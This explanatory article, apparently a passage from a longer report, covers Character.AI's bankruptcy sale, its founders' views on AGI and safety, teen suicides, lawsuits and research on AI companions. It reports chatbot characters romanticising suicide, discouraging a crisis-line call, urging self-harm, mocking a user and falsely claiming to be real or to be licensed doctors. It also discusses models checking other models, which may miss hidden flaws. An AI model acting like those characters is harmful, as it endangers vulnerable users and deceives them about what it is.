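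Disney had begun taking over parts of the business before the filing. In September 2025 it had demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters. A year later it hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer, and much of his technical team followed. This was the second time in about two years that a much larger company had hired away Character.AI's leadership. Business Insider reported that Disney was paying $60 million to hire 66 employees. The two companies had signed a services agreement on September 18, 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

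Disney then offered $20 million, a third of what it was paying for the staff, for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The licence does not include the app or users' chats. Another bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, formed in Delaware in November, offered $10 million for the consumer business. Despite an attempt to keep the bidder's backer secret, the judge required disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

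Both bidders won at the auction in December. Smirks and Pangs had raised its bid to more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the two bids are about 5% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. The court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

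The remaining dispute is over the users' conversations. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale, arguing that any buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. The company replied that Smirks and Pangs wants to run the service, not trade in data, and that users need their chat histories to carry on. It also promised not to transfer accounts belonging to anyone under 18, but this can protect only the minors it can identify. If a 14-year-old signed up with an adult's birth date and later age checks missed it, the new owner would get the account and everything in it.

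## What the founders said about AGI and safety, and what the record shows

The plan was to fund larger models through a chat service, and Shazeer openly linked it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

### An AGI company with a chat app

In April 2023 Shazeer said on the No Priors podcast that he wanted a company that was "both AGI first and product first". He thought the two aims would support each other if the product's quality depended almost entirely on the model's intelligence. In his interview with Wang that September, he said a narrower product would tempt engineers to write special rules that helped with nothing else. A character that could talk about anything would force them to improve the model in general and run it cheaply for huge numbers of people.

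He wanted AGI mainly because it could solve other problems, especially in medicine. People were dying of diseases that technology might cure, and he thought improving AI would help them sooner than working on medicine directly. He told Wang that AI seemed a few years away from being able to explain how to cure cancer, and that he couldn't imagine it would "not be able to build on itself".

Wang asked Shazeer whether he was afraid of AGI destroying the world. Shazeer joked that the world needed a pause of about four months, until his company had enough chips to train its model. When Wang took that as a no, Shazeer replied "No. Not yet", and said the company would work on the problem as the technology improved. Waiting was reasonable for the model he was running, which could remember only about the last half hour of a conversation. But if AI can build on itself, as he expected, there may be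 little time left to start that work once AI becomes dangerous.

In the same interview, Shazeer estimated how much AI the world's chips could provide. He expected there to be about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips after another year of production, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

2 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ operations = 2 × 10²¹ operations a second

2 × 10²¹ ÷ 8 × 10⁹ people = 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations a second per person

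A language model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each word it generates. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per word, so everyone on Earth could have slightly more than one word a second, or about 108,000 words a day.

The estimate assumes that every chip runs at full speed and does nothing but generate text. In practice, chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. But even at a tenth of full speed, each person would get almost 11,000 words a day, close to Shazeer's rough guess of how many words a person produces. He was right that there would be enough chips for nearly everyone to have an AI to talk to.

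Shazeer was too optimistic about cost. He estimated that an operation cost about $10⁻¹⁸, at which price a dollar would buy 5 million words. In 2025 Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on compute, and its users chatted for a reported 2 billion minutes in August. That works out to about half a cent a minute, which at Shazeer's price would buy 25,000 words, far more than a character writes in a minute. Training, idle chips and the processing of long conversations may explain part of the difference.

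By the summer of 2024, Shazeer sounded less attached to AGI. Garfinkle (2024), in *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI*, quotes him as doubting that he "particularly care[d] about AGI" in the sense of AI that can do everything a person can. This is compatible with his earlier aim, since an AI that cured cancer would not need to match people at everything else. He also said nobody really understood why language models work, and compared the field to alchemy.

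In February 2025, back at Google, Shazeer told Patel that he expected "a lot of acceleration" and had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. Patel described a possible future in which AI speeds up its own development and a model with the wrong goals becomes superhuman before anyone can correct it. Shazeer replied that as systems become more powerful, "you have to be more and more careful". He mainly proposed having language models check the output of other language models, because recognising a problem is easier than generating text.

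Patel pointed out that AI would increasingly write the checkers too. Jeff Dean, Shazeer's colleague at Google, answered that people should still decide which changes to adopt. Shazeer wanted developers to restrict as few uses as possible, but he opposed letting anyone create "a million evil software engineers".

Google had already used a simple version of his proposal in LaMDA, which graded its own draft replies for safety. The method works best when the harm is visible in the text. A flaw deliberately hidden in a large program may be harder to find than to write, and two similar models may both miss it.

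De Freitas has said much less in public than Shazeer. Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, quotes him as wanting to give everyone a "deeply personalized, super intelligence to help them live their best lives". Only Shazeer is on record about whether AGI could be dangerous.

### Why a friend could launch before a doctor

Shazeer's safety argument depended on the choice of product. He told Wang that a company launching an AI doctor would have to move slowly because false information could hurt patients, but an AI friend could launch quickly because it was entertainment, and making things up was "a feature". He asked what standard people hold a comic book to. He also thought users often knew far better than the company what the technology was good for, so it made sense to release it and see how they used it. He considered the technology ready and did not want to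 wait five years for researchers to solve all the problems.

Each Character.AI chat carried a reminder that everything characters say is made up. Shazeer told No Priors that the company's filters blocked pornography and were meant to stop characters from encouraging people to hurt themselves or others.

De Freitas defended the reminder in an October 2022 Washington Post article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. He compared it to the notice that a film is based on real events, which tells viewers to expect some invention and lets them enjoy the story without being "too afraid". He also said the company had a role in educating people because it was introducing the technology to the world. Only Shazeer made the distinction between doctors and friends, and only he praised hallucination.

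Both founders knew early on that some users wanted emotional support as well as fiction. Three weeks after the public launch, they told the Post about a user who said a chatbot had helped them through emotional struggles. Shazeer said in the same article that millions of people felt isolated or lonely, and by September 2023 he said billions. He told No Priors that many users were "lonely or troubled", that some adopted a video game character as a therapist, and that the use of characters for emotional support was "just terrific". He thought providing that support might not take much intelligence, since dogs comfort people with almost no language.

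There is a serious case for what he was doing. Many people have no friend to call at night and can't get an appointment with a therapist. Without an imperfect chatbot, they may have nobody to talk to, so delay would have been bad for them.

But this case undermines the comparison with comic books. If a character can comfort someone who is desperately lonely, it affects them enough to do harm as well. Shazeer called people's attachments to fictional characters "parasocial relationships", one-sided bonds with someone who doesn't know they exist. He told No Priors that Character.AI differed because the character now responds, and he was working on better memory because users wanted their virtual friends to remember them. A comic book can't remember its readers or respond to them, so it can't give a bad answer to one who says they want to die.

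The site did not keep to the distinction between friends and doctors either. By July 2023 a character called Psychologist had received 30 million messages. Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, told Metz that this was worrying because a psychologist is a trained professional and the chatbot almost certainly was not. In 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State sued the company in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc*, alleging that characters had posed as licensed doctors.

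The reminder that characters are made up was also weaker than De Freitas's comparison suggests. The LaMDA paper, which he and Shazeer co-authored, had warned that knowing this doesn't stop people from treating chatbots socially. Users could ask a character whether it was real, which viewers can't do with a film, and some characters said they were real.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits

Two teenagers who had confided in Character.AI characters died by suicide while Shazeer was still running the company: Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in February 2024.

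*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, summarises the families' allegations. Setzer's parents saw his mental health decline within a month or two after he started using the app. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about one character. Peralta's parents alleged that she withdrew from friends and family, and that in October 2023 she told a character she was planning to write a suicide letter. According to a 60 Minutes report that Kentucky cites, she mentioned her intention 55 times, and the app never alerted her parents or sought other help. If the count is right, the danger was easier to recognise than to respond to. A language model could have spotted such messages, as Shazeer later proposed for more powerful systems, but the company also needed a way to act on them.

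Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google in October 2024. A Texas mother whose son has autism filed the second such case that autumn. She later described it at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Her lawsuit also named both founders and accused Google of knowingly helping to develop the service. Google has denied any role in developing Character.AI's products, according to Horwitz. The founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, but Google's licensing deal with Character.AI came after both deaths.

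In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its characters' replies, much as it protects films and games. This argument resembled Shazeer's comic-book comparison. The founders argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025. She was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a language model's output counts as speech. She also allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let Garcia's lawyers seek more evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

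No court decided that question. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. The settlements don't establish which side was right.

Kentucky sued the company and both founders the same month. It alleges that they knew the technology could manipulate vulnerable people and released it without effective safeguards. It also argues that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts does not apply, because the company's own model generated the replies.

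Kentucky says the founders left Google after Blake Lemoine claimed in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, but they had left the year before. The episode can't show what they knew when they left, though it happened three months before they opened Character.AI to the public. Kentucky also alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged Google thought the technology "too dangerous to release", but in the No Priors interview that the state quotes, he spoke only of large companies' caution about risk. The warning in the LaMDA paper is better evidence of what they knew, because both founders co-authored the paper.

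### Was artificial friendship a low-risk first use?

The two deaths alone can't show whether Character.AI raises the risk of suicide. So many teenagers used the app that some would have died by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. Teenagers may also turn to a chatbot because they are becoming depressed. The conversations and research on users are stronger evidence.

Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users in 2025 and analysed more than 400,000 messages donated by 244 of them. People with few social connections were more likely to use characters for companionship, as Shazeer had expected. But people who used them this way tended to report lower well-being, especially if they chatted intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. The study can't show whether the chatting or the lower well-being came first.

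Experiments give more support to the founders. Julian De Freitas of Harvard (not the Character.AI founder) and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment the benefit continued over a week. The studies followed adults for short periods, so they don't show how several months of use affects a 14-year-old. The results also suggest that an AI companion affects people more than ordinary entertainment does, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

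Journalists who tested the service found failures that its filters should have caught. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide soon after Garcia sued. Some of their profiles promised expertise in suicide prevention, but the characters romanticised suicide in role-play, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. The reporters were looking for dangerous characters, so their tests don't show how often ordinary users met one. But Character.AI knew that troubled people used its service and could have run the same searches.

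In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, with filters on both their messages and the characters' replies. It also began notifying users after they had chatted for an hour without a break. By then the service had been public for more than two years and both founders had left. None of these measures required a scientific breakthrough, which weakens Shazeer's suggestion that the alternative to launching immediately was to wait for years. The company could have launched for adults first, or included the one-hour notice from the start.

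It isn't clear how well the changes worked. In October 2026 Kentucky released previously blacked-out passages alleging that characters had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting in 2025, after the teenage model arrived. The state says at least some users were children. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so we don't know whether the filters failed in ordinary use or someone was deliberately testing them. The company had at least one direct warning, because in March 2025 a user wrote to its help centre about a character that mocked them for being mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but a few tests by one reporter would probably miss a rare failure.

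In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, which the founders had chosen as their safe first product. Kentucky objects that teenagers could still use a feature called Stories, which let them set up romantic or violent scenarios between characters. The 60 Minutes researchers who had logged in with a false age could also click past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts and keep chatting.

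Several states began investigating the company after Garcia sued and have identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states also warned that the limits on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them.
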